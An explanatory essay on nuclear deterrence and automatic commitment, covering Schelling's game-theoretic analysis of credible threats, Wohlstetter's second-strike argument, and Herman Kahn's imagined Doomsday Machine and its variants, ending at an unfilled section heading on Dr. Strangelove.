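# Doomsday machines, the Soviet Perimeter system and the logic of automatic commitment

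## Why a threat to retaliate may not be believed

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. In the best-known example, a government announces that it will answer an attack with nuclear weapons, and a possible attacker concludes that attacking would leave it worse off. Deterrence depends on credibility, the degree to which the other side expects a government (or anyone else) to carry out its threat or promise.

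A threat to retaliate can be hard to believe because retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage. Striking back restores nothing and may bring a second, worse blow. A government that can still decide after an attack whether to carry out the threat has good reasons to hold back, and the attacker can see those reasons in advance.

One remedy is an automatic commitment, an arrangement that carries out a threat or promise when a stated condition occurs, without anyone making a new decision. The American strategist Herman Kahn imagined the extreme case, a Doomsday Machine that would destroy all human life if a state crossed a stated line. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a more limited system meant to get a launch order to its missiles after an attack had killed the people who would normally give it. An automatic commitment can also back a promise, such as a guarantee that a country will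 keep access to an AI system that someone else runs.

### Which threats are in doubt

In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that the national border separates threats that are believed without effort from those that are not. As a first approximation, which he called very tentative, other states assume that a government will defend its homeland, but the government has to work to make its other threats believable. Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, though he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had first needed to work out whether this was the right policy. By contrast, a government could have considered declaring war on Germany over Poland and decided against it.

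Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, distinguished three kinds of deterrence. A country may try to deter a direct attack on itself, use the threat of strategic war to deter other very provocative acts, or rely on limited responses, military or not, to make lesser aggression unprofitable. The second kind of threat is the hardest to believe, because carrying it out could harm the threatener far more than the provocation did.

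### A game with two moves

The problem can be stated precisely using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each outcome has a payoff for each player, a number that represents how good or bad the outcome is for that player. In this case, an attacker moves first, and a defender sees the move and then responds.

| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
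|---|---|---|
| The attacker refrains | 0 | 0 |
| The attacker strikes and the defender yields | +10 | −20 |
| The attacker strikes and the defender retaliates | −100 | −100 |

Solving such a game starts with the last decision. Once attacked, the defender can yield and end at −20 or retaliate and end at −100, so it yields. The attacker can foresee this, so it compares 0 for refraining with +10 for an unanswered attack, and attacks. An oath to retaliate, sworn the day before, doesn't change the outcome because it doesn't change the defender's payoffs.

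If the defender can no longer yield, the attacker gets 0 by refraining and −100 by attacking, so it refrains. Having fewer options leaves the defender better off, at 0 instead of −20, without firing a weapon. Schelling described many ways a government might get rid of an option.

The result depends on how each side ranks the outcomes, and on whether the attacker believes that the defender has no way out, more than on the particular numbers. If the defender's −100 were −21, it would still yield. If it were −1,000 and the defender had no option to yield, the attacker would still refrain. In *Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) disputed the idea that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than oneself.

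A threat to retaliate can deter an attacker who thinks it will probably not be carried out. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker assigns to retaliation. An attack is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 1/11, about 9 percent. Schelling derived the same threshold in general form, as 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the attacker's loss divided by its gain (here 10). The worse the punishment is compared with the prize, the less likely retaliation has to seem. This is probably the best reason to think that nuclear deterrence is sturdier than the bare game suggests, though it does not help a defender whose threat the attacker dismisses altogether.

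### What the solution assumes

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The game above has two. In one, the attacker strikes and the defender yields. In the other, the attacker refrains because the defender's strategy is to retaliate. The second looks like successful deterrence, but it depends on a bluff that the attacker never tests. As Slantchev (2014) explains in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, a Nash equilibrium requires a strategy to be optimal at the start of the game, but does not require that a player would still want to follow it later. The German economist Reinhard Selten fixed this by formalizing the method of working backwards as subgame perfection, which requires each player's strategy to be a best response from every decision point onward, including points that the players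 never reach. Only the first equilibrium meets this requirement.

Selten's criterion of subgame perfection conflicts with older thinking about deterrence. Zagare (2023), who builds his own theory on the criterion, points out that classical deterrence theory allowed the same player to be rational at one moment in a game and conditionally irrational at another. The defender acts rationally in peacetime but, after the attack, does something that leaves it worse off. The criterion rules this out because it defines rationality as choosing the best outcome still available at each moment, a definition some philosophers dispute.

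The solution also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. Slantchev shows why this matters with a three-step game in which a challenger may escalate, a defender may resist, and the challenger must then attack or back down. The challenger loses 10 by backing down. If it would lose 12 by going to war, it would back down if the defender resisted, so the defender would resist and the challenger never escalates. If it would lose only 1 by going to war, it would attack if the defender resisted. The defender, for whom war is worse than giving way in both versions, therefore gives way, and the challenger escalates. The outcome depends on the challenger's payoff from war, which the defender may have to guess.

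Schelling noted that committing firmly, by giving up the option to yield, can go wrong if the defender misjudges what the attacker wants, fails to get the message across, or faces an attacker that has already committed itself and cannot stop. Suppose that, in the game above, a share *P* of attackers would strike despite the commitment. The defender then expects −100*P*, against −20 if it keeps its options open, so the commitment is better only if *P* is below one in five.

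The −20 figure suits a limited attack, an attack on an ally, or a strike on military forces that spares the cities and leaves them as hostages. It no longer fits once an attack has destroyed most of what the defender cares about, because the defender then has little left to lose, and anger or duty may well be enough to lead it to retaliate. Schelling had this sort of case in mind when he treated some threats as believable without any special arrangement.

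Finally, the players in the game meet only once, and nobody else is watching. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that a reputation for keeping one's word can be the main reason threats and promises are credible. A government that lets one provocation pass invites others, and its allies notice. In the game, retaliation would be the better choice only if reputation were worth more than 80 to the defender. That is easy to imagine in a border dispute, where the payoffs are small and the next dispute is a year away. It is much harder to imagine in the middle of a nuclear war, because a reputation is valuable only to a government that expects to keep making threats.

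### Unwilling or unable

The defender in the game could strike back but would rather not, whereas a real defender may be willing to strike back but unable to. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, attacked the then common view that a few bombs on each side were enough to keep the peace. A journalist had written that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) replied that this assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that even if the bombers were scattered over ten sites in the strongest shelters, each would have around a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

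Deterrence required what Wohlstetter called a "capability to strike second", meaning the ability to retaliate with the nuclear forces that survive an attack. He set out six hurdles for any such force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. He noted that the attacker can study all six and choose the one where the force is weakest.

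The hurdle to retaliation most relevant to automatic systems is the decision to launch. Working missiles are useless if nobody with authority is alive to order their launch, or if the order cannot get through. A decapitating strike is an attack meant to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or cutting their communications before they can order it.

According to *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, a Nautilus Institute survey of the literature, the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that a Soviet first strike would still have brought massive American retaliation, though perhaps a less coherent one. By the arithmetic above, an attacker would need to be more than 90 percent sure of preventing any response for the gamble to be worth taking.

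A government that fears an attack would destroy its ability to retaliate can launch on warning, which means firing on the evidence of sensors before any attacking warhead has exploded. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes a closely related American capability to respond while under attack, before the attack has destroyed most of the nuclear forces, their command system and even the president. Leaders have to diagnose the attack, decide and give the order in a hurry, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that this "could easily backfire catastrophically". Launch on warning also leaves the decision with human beings, so it doesn't make the threat more believable to enemies who think the government would not give the order.

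If the defender is unable to retaliate, the game has no retaliation branch, and the attacker compares 0 for holding back with +10 for attacking, however determined the defender is. People confuse inability with unwillingness because both lower the attacker's estimate of *p*, which is the chance that the defender would be able to retaliate multiplied by the chance that it would then choose to. If the defender is 15 percent likely to be able and 50 percent likely to be willing, *p* is 7.5 percent, and the attack goes ahead.

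Unwillingness and inability to retaliate need different remedies. Deeper bunkers and spare radio links don't help if the president would rather yield than lose the remaining cities, and a display of resolve doesn't help if the attacker expects to kill the person displaying it. The Doomsday Machine addresses unwillingness, because once it is running, nobody can choose a payoff of −20 over one of −100. It would also keep working after its owners were dead, but a government worried only about that could make do with much less. Perimeter mainly addressed inability, for the case in which leaders willing to retaliate were already dead.

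### Threats and promises

Schelling defines a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, but if he says he will call the police he is only giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. Promises share the difficulty when keeping them is burdensome, because someone who has already received what he bargained for would often rather not pay.

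Threats and promises differ in when they have to be carried out. In Schelling's words, "a promise is costly when it succeeds, a threat when it fails." If the threat of retaliation works, the defender never has to use its weapons. If a government promises aid to a neighbour that disarms, and the neighbour disarms, the government owes the aid. Threatening to blow up the room when a milder threat would have worked therefore does the threatener no harm if the other person complies, but promising more than necessary means giving more than necessary. A threatener has some reason for moderation only because the threat might fail.

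A threat that works is never carried out, so outsiders cannot easily tell a sincere one from a bluff. The other side can, however, observe each promise kept, and Myerson suggests building confidence by exchanging small rewards before large ones. But Schelling held that enforcing a promise takes an authority able to punish a breach and some way of detecting one. He cited the disarmament talks of his day, where both could be missing even if the two sides badly wanted an agreement.

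Deterrence also requires the attacker to believe that it will be left alone if it behaves. According to Myerson, a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of the same punishment without one. If the attacker in the game expects a 50 percent chance of the −100 payoff whatever it does, refraining is worth −50 and attacking is worth −45, so attacking is the better choice. A retaliation system that might go off without provocation therefore weakens the threat it was built to support.

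## Schelling on gaining strength by giving up choices

In the game of attack and retaliation, a defender who can no longer yield gets 0 instead of −20. Schelling found the same effect in wage talks, house sales and road traffic. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school while reading reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, though not the book itself. *An Essay on Bargaining* later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which extended the argument to nuclear threats.

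One of Schelling's examples is a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. If the buyer says he will not pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain by paying $17,000. So the buyer bets a third person $5,000, in an enforceable contract, that he will not pay more than $16,000. At $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him, so he would refuse. Once he shows the seller the contract, the seller must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

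The bet settles in advance what the buyer will do. A deterrent threat is more complicated because it has to settle how the threatener will respond to a move that the other side has not made and, if the threat works, will never make.

### What each method gives up

An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who advances knows that the army will have to fight. The blog Athenarium relates an ancient case from *Arms and Influence*: with a Persian army in pursuit, Xenophon placed his Greeks with their backs to an impassable ravine. This left the enemy with what Schelling, borrowing a legal phrase, called the "last clear chance" to avoid a fight. In the same way, a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves the other driver as the only person able to prevent the crash. Burning bridges suits a defender who wants the enemy to stay put. To make an enemy withdraw,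 the army has to be unable to stay where it is, which Schelling illustrated with an army that sets fire to the grass behind it while the wind blows toward the enemy.

Someone who hands a decision to an agent with fixed instructions can no longer change the terms. If a board of directors authorizes its buyer to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the buyer cannot offer more. The agent may also have different motives. An insurance company will sue over an accident where a private motorist would settle, because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents. Schelling noted that it can be rational to choose irrational agents, such as the thugs and sadists used to guard prisoners. In one of his numerical games, a player who pays a third party to take over his decision ends up with 3 instead of 1. He also cited the argument that European governments should be given nuclear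 weapons because in some crises they would hesitate less than the United States. A machine is the extreme case of such an agent, since nobody can plead with it or offer it better terms.

Negotiators who stake their reputation keep every option open, but backing down would hurt them. Union leaders may persuade their members that the company can afford $2 an hour and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. They then cannot accept $1.60 without risking their own positions, and the company can see this. The method needs an audience, because nobody can think less of a negotiator for giving way if the first demand or the final settlement stays secret. A side with no public of its own may therefore press for closed talks. The reputational loss from backing down must also exceed the extra loss from carrying out the threat, which is 80 in the nuclear game.

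One side can gain an advantage by breaking off communication so that it cannot hear the other's answer. If a couple are arguing by telephone about where to have dinner, the one who names a restaurant and hangs up wins. Schelling advised soldiers facing a riot to avoid eye contact and act as if they could not tell one rioter from another, so that no threat against them could get through. The tactic works only if the other side knows that nobody is listening. If it wrongly believes its threat was received, it may have to carry the threat out, and both sides lose.

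Troops stationed as a tripwire remove the option of staying out of a war. According to Schelling, the American divisions in Western Europe were there to convince the Soviet government that the United States would be in any European war whether it wanted to be or not. He thought the presence of the soldiers' wives and children might have been a more persuasive commitment than the troops themselves. The journalist Walter Lippmann compared such a force to a jeweller's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, but not without causing an uproar.

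A tripwire also helps against "salami tactics", in which an aggressor makes a series of gains, each too small to be worth a war. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* give a hypothetical example in West Berlin. The East Germans close the corridor to the city as an exercise of sovereignty, then offer to supply the city themselves, and Soviet forces control it while Western governments are still asking whether an invasion has begun. Troops in the way make it easier to tell whether one has. Their government could still choose to give way after losing them, so a tripwire is a weaker commitment than burning a bridge.

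### Why the other side has to know in time

In May 1957 striking railway workers in Japan sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and stopped 192 trains. Schelling described how an engine driver could make such strikers move. The driver sets the throttle to a slow forward speed, climbs down where everyone can see him, walks through the station and gets back on when the train catches up. The strikers could count on him to brake while he was in the cab, but once he has left it, only they can prevent their deaths. They can defeat the tactic by chaining themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but they have to convince him that they have done this before he leaves the cab, because afterwards he can't stop the train in time.

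A commitment can influence the other side only while that side still has a choice to make. Schelling observed that the best defence against a threat is therefore to do the forbidden thing before anyone makes the threat. For example, a police officer with numbered tickets that he cannot erase writes down the car's licence number before he speaks to the driver, so any threat from the driver comes too late.

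Telling the other side about a commitment is often not enough, because anyone can claim to be committed. The other side needs evidence, which can be hard to provide. A person can post a signed cheque, for example, but cannot prove over the telephone that it is signed. Evidence can also help the enemy. Demonstrating a weapon to prove that it works helps the enemy design a defence, and stationing troops ahead of time reveals where they are. But a government gains nothing by giving up its freedom to choose if nobody knows it has done so, which makes it puzzling that the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

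### When both sides commit at once

Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When a buyer and seller bargain there, whoever first names a price with those words wins, because the other can only accept or walk away. He then supposed that they bargain by post, and that the buyer signs a binding letter at $16,000 while the seller's binding letter at $19,000 is already on its way. Either commitment would have worked alone, but together they prevent a sale that both wanted.

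In the nuclear version, an attacker would order an advance it cannot recall on the same day that the defender gives up its power to yield. Both would end at −100. In principle this danger restrains both sides, since each has to consider that the other may already have committed itself. It restrains a side less if that side is known to be unreachable by messages, because nobody can warn it in time.

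After such a collision, or after any threat that has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment. They may still be unable to, because each way out leads to a different settlement and they disagree about which to take. If the commitment rests on reputation, the committed side also needs to save face by interpreting its words so that backing down does not break its promise. Adversaries sometimes help each other find such an interpretation. Neither side can back out of an automatic system this way unless its builders included a way to stop it.

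### The threat that leaves something to chance

A government that says it *may* retaliate usually sounds weak, because it has kept the decision for itself and the attacker can guess how it will decide. Schelling saw an exception when the outcome is partly out of the threatener's hands. Someone who says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" won't be believed, because he would have to choose to drown. He can make a believable threat by rocking the boat until it might tip over, because it could then tip without his choosing it.

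Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognizable risk of war that one does not completely control. He pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper, where two adversaries roped together may slip despite every effort. At the edge of a cliff, by contrast, either could look down and decide not to jump, and the other would know it. In a crisis, the element of chance comes from false alarms, broken communications, officers acting on delegated authority, and even who happens to be in the room when leaders make a hurried decision.

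Schelling suggested thinking of the Western forces in Europe as a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the odds of general war rising as the enemy moves from one to the next. On this view, even a local war that the West expected to lose could deter the enemy, because fighting it would put both sides at risk of a much larger one. An opponent who defies the threat and escapes unharmed has not shown that it was a bluff, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

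Schelling's purest example is a small black box containing a roulette wheel and a device that would certainly start a total war. Its owner sets it going, tells his opponent the odds on each daily spin, and demonstrates that it will keep spinning until the opponent meets his demands and that he cannot stop it. The risk has to be small, because a box certain to go off on the first day might destroy everyone before the opponent had time to comply. A risk of 1 percent a week leaves time to think and still adds up to nearly 10 percent over ten weeks. Schelling added in a footnote that the tactic may be safer the more automatic the box is, because an opponent who sees that the owner cannot lose his nerve has less reason to wait and find out.

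### How large a risk to threaten

The defender can use the payoffs of the nuclear game to choose the odds of disaster. Suppose that if the attacker carries on, disaster follows with probability *p* and each side loses 100. Otherwise, the defender yields and the attacker gains its 10. An attacker who can be deterred still stops once *p* exceeds about 9 percent.

Some attackers will carry on regardless. Let *h* be their share among the attackers that the defender might face, and assume that the defender cannot tell in advance which kind it has met. Against one of them it expects −100*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which comes to −20 − 80*p*. Against any other attacker it expects 0. On average, then, the threat is worth −*h*(20 + 80*p*), while yielding without a threat is worth −20. The threat does at least as well as yielding if

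*p* ≤ 0.25 × (1/*h* − 1).

If half of all attackers are beyond deterrence, the ceiling is 25 percent, and any risk between 9 and 25 percent is usable. If 80 percent are beyond deterrence, the ceiling drops to about 6 percent, which is too low to deter anyone. A risk high enough to deter the remaining attackers would do the defender more harm than good, so no threat is worth making. This is the case whenever *h* exceeds 11/15, about 73 percent. If the threat is certain to be carried out (*p* = 1), *h* can be no more than one in five, the same limit as for a firm commitment.

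| Share of attackers who carry on regardless | Yielding | Threat with a 10% risk | Certain threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20 | −2.8 | −10 |
| 20% | −20 | −5.6 | −20 |
| 50% | −20 | −14 | −50 |
| 80% | −20 | −22.4 | −80 |

The certain threat does worse than the 10 percent threat in every row, even where it does better than yielding. Both threats stop exactly the same attackers, but the certain threat leads to disaster more often when the defender meets an attacker that neither would stop. The best threat in this model is therefore the smallest that works, just above 9 percent.

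That conclusion assumes that attackers either are deterred by a 9 percent risk or cannot be deterred at all. Schelling compared the two groups to burglars who steal for money and burglars who steal for fun. If attackers differ by degrees, a higher risk stops more of them and the best *p* rises, perhaps by a lot. A defender would need to know a good deal about its enemies to estimate how much.

He also considered threats that can go off by accident even when the opponent complies. In his example, a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will kill them both unless the gun goes out of the window. The car may crash before the hitchhiker understands what is happening. If an accident of this kind is half as likely as the threatened disaster, then with the nuclear payoffs the threat is worth making only if *p* is below 40 percent, even if every attacker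 can be deterred. If an accident were at least a fifth as likely, a threat certain to be carried out would never be better than yielding.

### Can governments bind themselves, and do they want to?

Many commitments fail. In the house sale, the seller can offer the holder of the bet a modest sum to cancel it, pointing out that the house will otherwise sell at $16,000 and the holder will collect nothing. Schelling admitted that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves, and that most of the methods they try are ambiguous or uncertain. Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he also granted that nations sometimes make threats sincerely and then change their minds.

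The buyer could make his bet harder to undo by placing it with many people instead of one. More generally, Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment when the time comes to carry out a threat, because any loophole the opponent can see weakens the threat in advance. In 1950, for example, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the announcement was not convincing.

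An unreliable commitment can still deter an attack. In the nuclear game, even if there is an 80% chance that the commitment won't hold, the attacker faces about twice the risk needed to deter it.

Leaders often prefer to keep their options open, which is a difficulty for the theory. Schelling wrote that the United States could not find, or could not bring itself to trust, a persuasive way to commit itself to massive retaliation against certain kinds of aggression. In 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles hoped for a less drastic approach, with local defences strong enough that an aggressor would have to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war. This would leave the decision to start a nuclear war to the other side without binding anyone in Washington. According to *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* in Military Strategy Magazine, Schelling later claimed that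 his theories had never directly influenced American policy in the Cold War, though the article holds that his concepts informed it in subtler ways.

Keeping options open may also have been sensible. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute argued in 1964 that ambiguity about one's intentions could deter almost as well as an ironclad guarantee, and would be more prudent if deterrence failed. Schelling thought that leaving the enemy uncertain helped only if the uncertainty was about events the threatener could not control. If the enemy had to guess what the threatener would choose, it would guess that the threatener would yield.

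His answer is convincing only when the attacker knows the defender's payoffs. An attacker who sees a 10 percent chance that the defending government is angry or proud enough to retaliate has the same reason not to attack as one facing a roulette wheel that triggers retaliation 10 percent of the time. Myerson (2009) remarks that Schelling taught through particular examples instead of general mathematical theories, and this left others to work out what happens when the payoffs are uncertain. One of them, the political scientist Robert Powell, modelled nuclear brinkmanship as a contest in which neither side knows how resolved the other is.

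Uncertainty also makes calculations of risk less reliable. The Naval Institute's writer pointed out that estimates of tolerable American casualties in a nuclear exchange ranged from two million to almost 100 million, and that nobody could be sure the Soviet leaders counted losses in the same way. Governments could also misread signals. Americans promoted the missile submarine as a weapon for retaliation only, but the Soviet government apparently saw it as a means of surprise attack. If each side misjudges the other's losses, or the odds the other has set, a defender may threaten a risk it believes is comfortably above 9 percent while the attacker puts it at 5 percent.

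## Kahn's Doomsday Machine and why he rejected it

Herman Kahn imagined a machine that would answer an attack with certainty and kill everyone on Earth, including its owners. Schelling's roulette box, by contrast, exposes both sides to a small chance of war each day. Kahn did not want anyone to build his machine, and used it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) to show what goes wrong when people judge a weapon only by how strongly it deters. John Wohlstetter (2010) writes in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts from Kahn's writings, that the book grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies. Kahn made the same argument in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960), an essay that differs from the book in a few details.

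### The cobalt bomb

The idea of a weapon that could kill everyone was already ten years old when Kahn wrote. In February 1950, before anyone had tested a hydrogen bomb, four scientists discussed the weapon on NBC radio, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed their remarks as *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). One of them, the physicist Leo Szilard, warned of what became known as the cobalt bomb. Smith describes it in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real* as one or more massive hydrogen bombs in a jacket of cobalt. The explosion would turn the metal into cobalt-60, a radioactive form with a half-life of about five years. Winds would have time to carry it around the world, and people in shelters could not wait for it to decay.

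Another of the four, Harrison Brown, told listeners that radioactive material would drift with the wind and kill people, animals, insects and plants. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that many responsible scientists feared that exaggerated claims would cause public panic. The dispute lasted for decades. In 1982, the physicist Edward Teller told the writer Daniel Ellsberg that thermonuclear weapons could not possibly kill more than a quarter of the Earth's population.

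### Three imagined devices

Kahn asked his readers to assume that a country could build, for about $10 billion, a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. The owner would bury it, perhaps thousands of feet down, and connect it to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. Kahn did not specify how it would kill, though in a note to the essay he guessed that it would involve enormous amounts of radioactivity or a major change of climate. He thought that some especially well-prepared groups might survive. Air Force Magazine reprinted his description of the machine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

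This was the Doomsday Machine. Kahn described it alongside two variations.

| Device | What sets it off | What it destroys | What people can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Machine | Nuclear explosions over the owner's country (Kahn suggested five) | All human life | Nothing, once the computer is running |
| Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine | Any act on a published list of forbidden acts | All human life | Nothing, once the list is in force |
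| Homicide Pact Machine | A direct attack by one side on the other | Both societies | In Kahn's description, nothing, though he mentioned no computer that would fire the weapons |

The devices serve Kahn's three types of deterrence. Type I deters a direct attack, Type II deters other very provocative acts, such as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and Type III deters lesser provocations.

Kahn wrote that the Doomsday Machine would seem to be the "ideal" Type I deterrent, barring coding errors. If the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered an attack, he would die along with his population. Kahn pointed out that most deterrents kill populations but not decision makers.

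The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends the same threat to Types II and III. Its owner would write a detailed "Soviet Criminal Code" listing everything the Soviet Union must not do, then announce that the computer, supplied with information about world affairs, would blow up the world if it detected a violation. In theory the owner could then stop worrying about defence, but Kahn thought the Soviet government would rush to build its own machine and publish a rival code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because paragraph 1 of each would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine. Even with only one code, nobody could write unambiguous rules for most Type III provocations, and the first disagreement over what a rule meant would destroy the world.

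The Homicide Pact Machine, which Kahn calls the Suicide Pact Machine in his essay, needs no new invention. Each side keeps forces able to destroy the other, and neither buys effective defences for its own people. Kahn expected humanitarians and neutral countries to prefer it, since it would spare most of the world. Its owners would also avoid the bizarre fate of being killed by their own equipment. Kahn remarked that intellectuals might not care about that difference, but policymakers talked as if they would rather be killed by the enemy.

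### Six properties of a deterrent

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accident, and controllable. He thought the Doomsday Machine would probably beat any existing or proposed weapon on the first five.

The machine would be as frightening as any deterrent could be. It would also be inexorable, meaning that an enemy could not stop it. Destroying it before it went off would be almost impossible, because the electromagnetic signal to trigger it would travel faster than the shock wave of an attacking bomb. It would be simple, whereas an ordinary retaliatory force needs many complicated parts to work together almost perfectly in the strange conditions after an attack. And no leader could hold back the retaliation out of pity or in response to enemy threats.

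The machine would be persuasive because anyone could understand it. It would probably cost little compared with what governments already spent on weapons. Accidents would be less likely than with missile submarines or bombers on airborne alert, because the machine would have few buttons and its designers could see where trouble might arise. Kahn still considered the chance of accidental or unauthorized use too high.

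Kahn objected that the Doomsday Machine could not be controlled. If deterrence broke down, he wrote, it would kill too many people "and kill them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. He then considered removing the computer and letting leaders decide when to set off the device. He rejected that as well, because neither the United States nor its allies would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the world.

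The scale troubled him, so he asked how many lives a government would risk to protect itself. He thought the United States and its NATO allies would reluctantly accept the possibility of 100 to 200 million immediate deaths if Type I deterrence failed, partly because they considered failure unlikely. He thought they would hesitate over a more reliable system that put one or two billion lives at risk, and might prefer a weaker deterrent whose failure would do less damage.

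The world then had about three billion people, so the Doomsday Machine would kill 15 to 30 times as many people as a war that killed 100 to 200 million. Its chance of failure would have to be 15 to 30 times smaller just to keep the expected number of deaths the same. Even this comparison gives human extinction no weight beyond the individual deaths.

### What the machine showed about all-out retaliation

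An officer who scored weapons only on the first five properties might rank the Doomsday Machine first. Yet almost everyone who heard of it rejected it. Kahn concluded that either some of the weapons then under discussion were also unacceptable or people were discussing weapons in the wrong way, and very likely both. He added that the weapons of 1960 were not even close to being Doomsday Machines. He made the comparison partly to satirize extreme versions of "Finite Deterrence", the view that a limited force able to devastate the enemy's cities is enough to keep the peace.

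The Homicide Pact was closer to actual policy. Kahn claimed that NATO had followed something like it half-intentionally and that the United States had come very close to adopting it. He saw no sign that the Soviet Union would keep "their part of the bargain" by giving up its efforts to fight and survive a nuclear war. A country that had relied on the pact would have no protection for its people when deterrence failed.

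Relying on all-out retaliation also makes Type II and Type III threats unconvincing. Kahn imagined a new Berlin crisis in which the United States could deter a direct attack but had neglected its other forces. American negotiators would hint at a very violent response if the Soviets put pressure on the city, but would be afraid to say what it was because no specific threat would be believable. Kahn thought that threatening mutual homicide over anything less than a direct attack would fail even if the government meant it, particularly if the challenge was ambiguous.

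Kahn preferred threats that a government could survive carrying out. If the Soviets took Berlin, the United States could raise its defence budget to around $100 billion a year and buy large forces for limited wars, which would leave the Soviet Union worse off than if it had left the city alone. If they invaded Western Europe, the United States could evacuate its cities, put its forces on high alert and deliver an ultimatum. The Soviets would have more reason to believe the ultimatum once the 60 million people in the 50 largest cities were no longer hostages. These threats left the decision to leaders, but an evacuation would make a crisis more dangerous while they were deciding because, as Kahn acknowledged, the Soviets might respond by striking first.

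Kahn's comparison also shows a difficulty with automatic commitments. Sensors can fairly easily detect explosions over a country's own territory, but other governments already tend to believe that a country will respond to a large direct attack. Threats against lesser provocations have the most credibility to gain from automation, but they are the hardest to turn into a rule that a computer can apply.

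### Why he expected nobody to build it

Kahn had once hesitated to discuss the machine for fear that an overenthusiastic colonel would issue a formal requirement for one. But in two years of briefings he found that senior officers disliked the idea, because it looked unprofessional and in a way threatened them with a fourth armed service. Senior civilians liked it even less. Some intellectuals, especially certain scientists and engineers, were more receptive, which disturbed him. He judged that most decision makers would sooner accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy the machine. He based this on reactions in briefings, when no crisis was forcing a choice, and the remark about a fourth service suggests that some officers had institutional reasons for objecting.

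Other governments would be alarmed too. In passages that John Wohlstetter reproduces, Kahn argued that a country's forces must not look too dangerous to the country itself, its allies, neutral countries or even its enemies. Allies must believe they could survive a general war. People in neutral countries, perhaps two-thirds of humanity, felt that the world belonged to them too, even though they had no part in the quarrel. An enemy who felt too insecure might take drastic action to end the anxiety. Kahn wrote that many people would see the building of a Doomsday Machine as the greatest provocation short of an attack, and some would think it worse than an attack.

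Moral and political objections aside, Kahn thought the main reason neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would build a Doomsday Machine was that both were "status quo powers". The United States already had a great deal, and the Soviet Union expected to gain more without running excessive risks. According to Ellsberg, Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither country had built one or would build one.

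Kahn also argued that a Doomsday Machine could not survive the searching review its cost would prompt. The physicist W. H. Clark soon challenged the premise that it would be expensive. Time magazine reported his view that both powers could already build near-Doomsday bombs, and that these were disturbingly simple and inexpensive. Kahn himself noted that many scientists expected the price to fall.

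Kahn could imagine a cautious government wishing in a crisis that it had bought the machine, but the crisis would be over before one could be built. He worried more about a state with less to lose. His example was Germany in 1933, a rich and technically able country desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything, though he added in a note that this was an extreme view of Germany. He considered China the most likely candidate over the next decade or two.

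Kahn thought such a state would be more likely to use the machine as a shield than to demand concessions by threatening to end the world. Safe from direct attack, the state could be as aggressive as it liked toward its neighbours and threaten to destroy two or three cities of anyone who interfered. He also described a more elaborate kind of blackmail, in which a state lowers the Earth's temperature by five degrees a year through a process that only it can reverse. He argued that Washington and Moscow had a clear common interest in preventing such situations.

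### What Dr. Strangelove added

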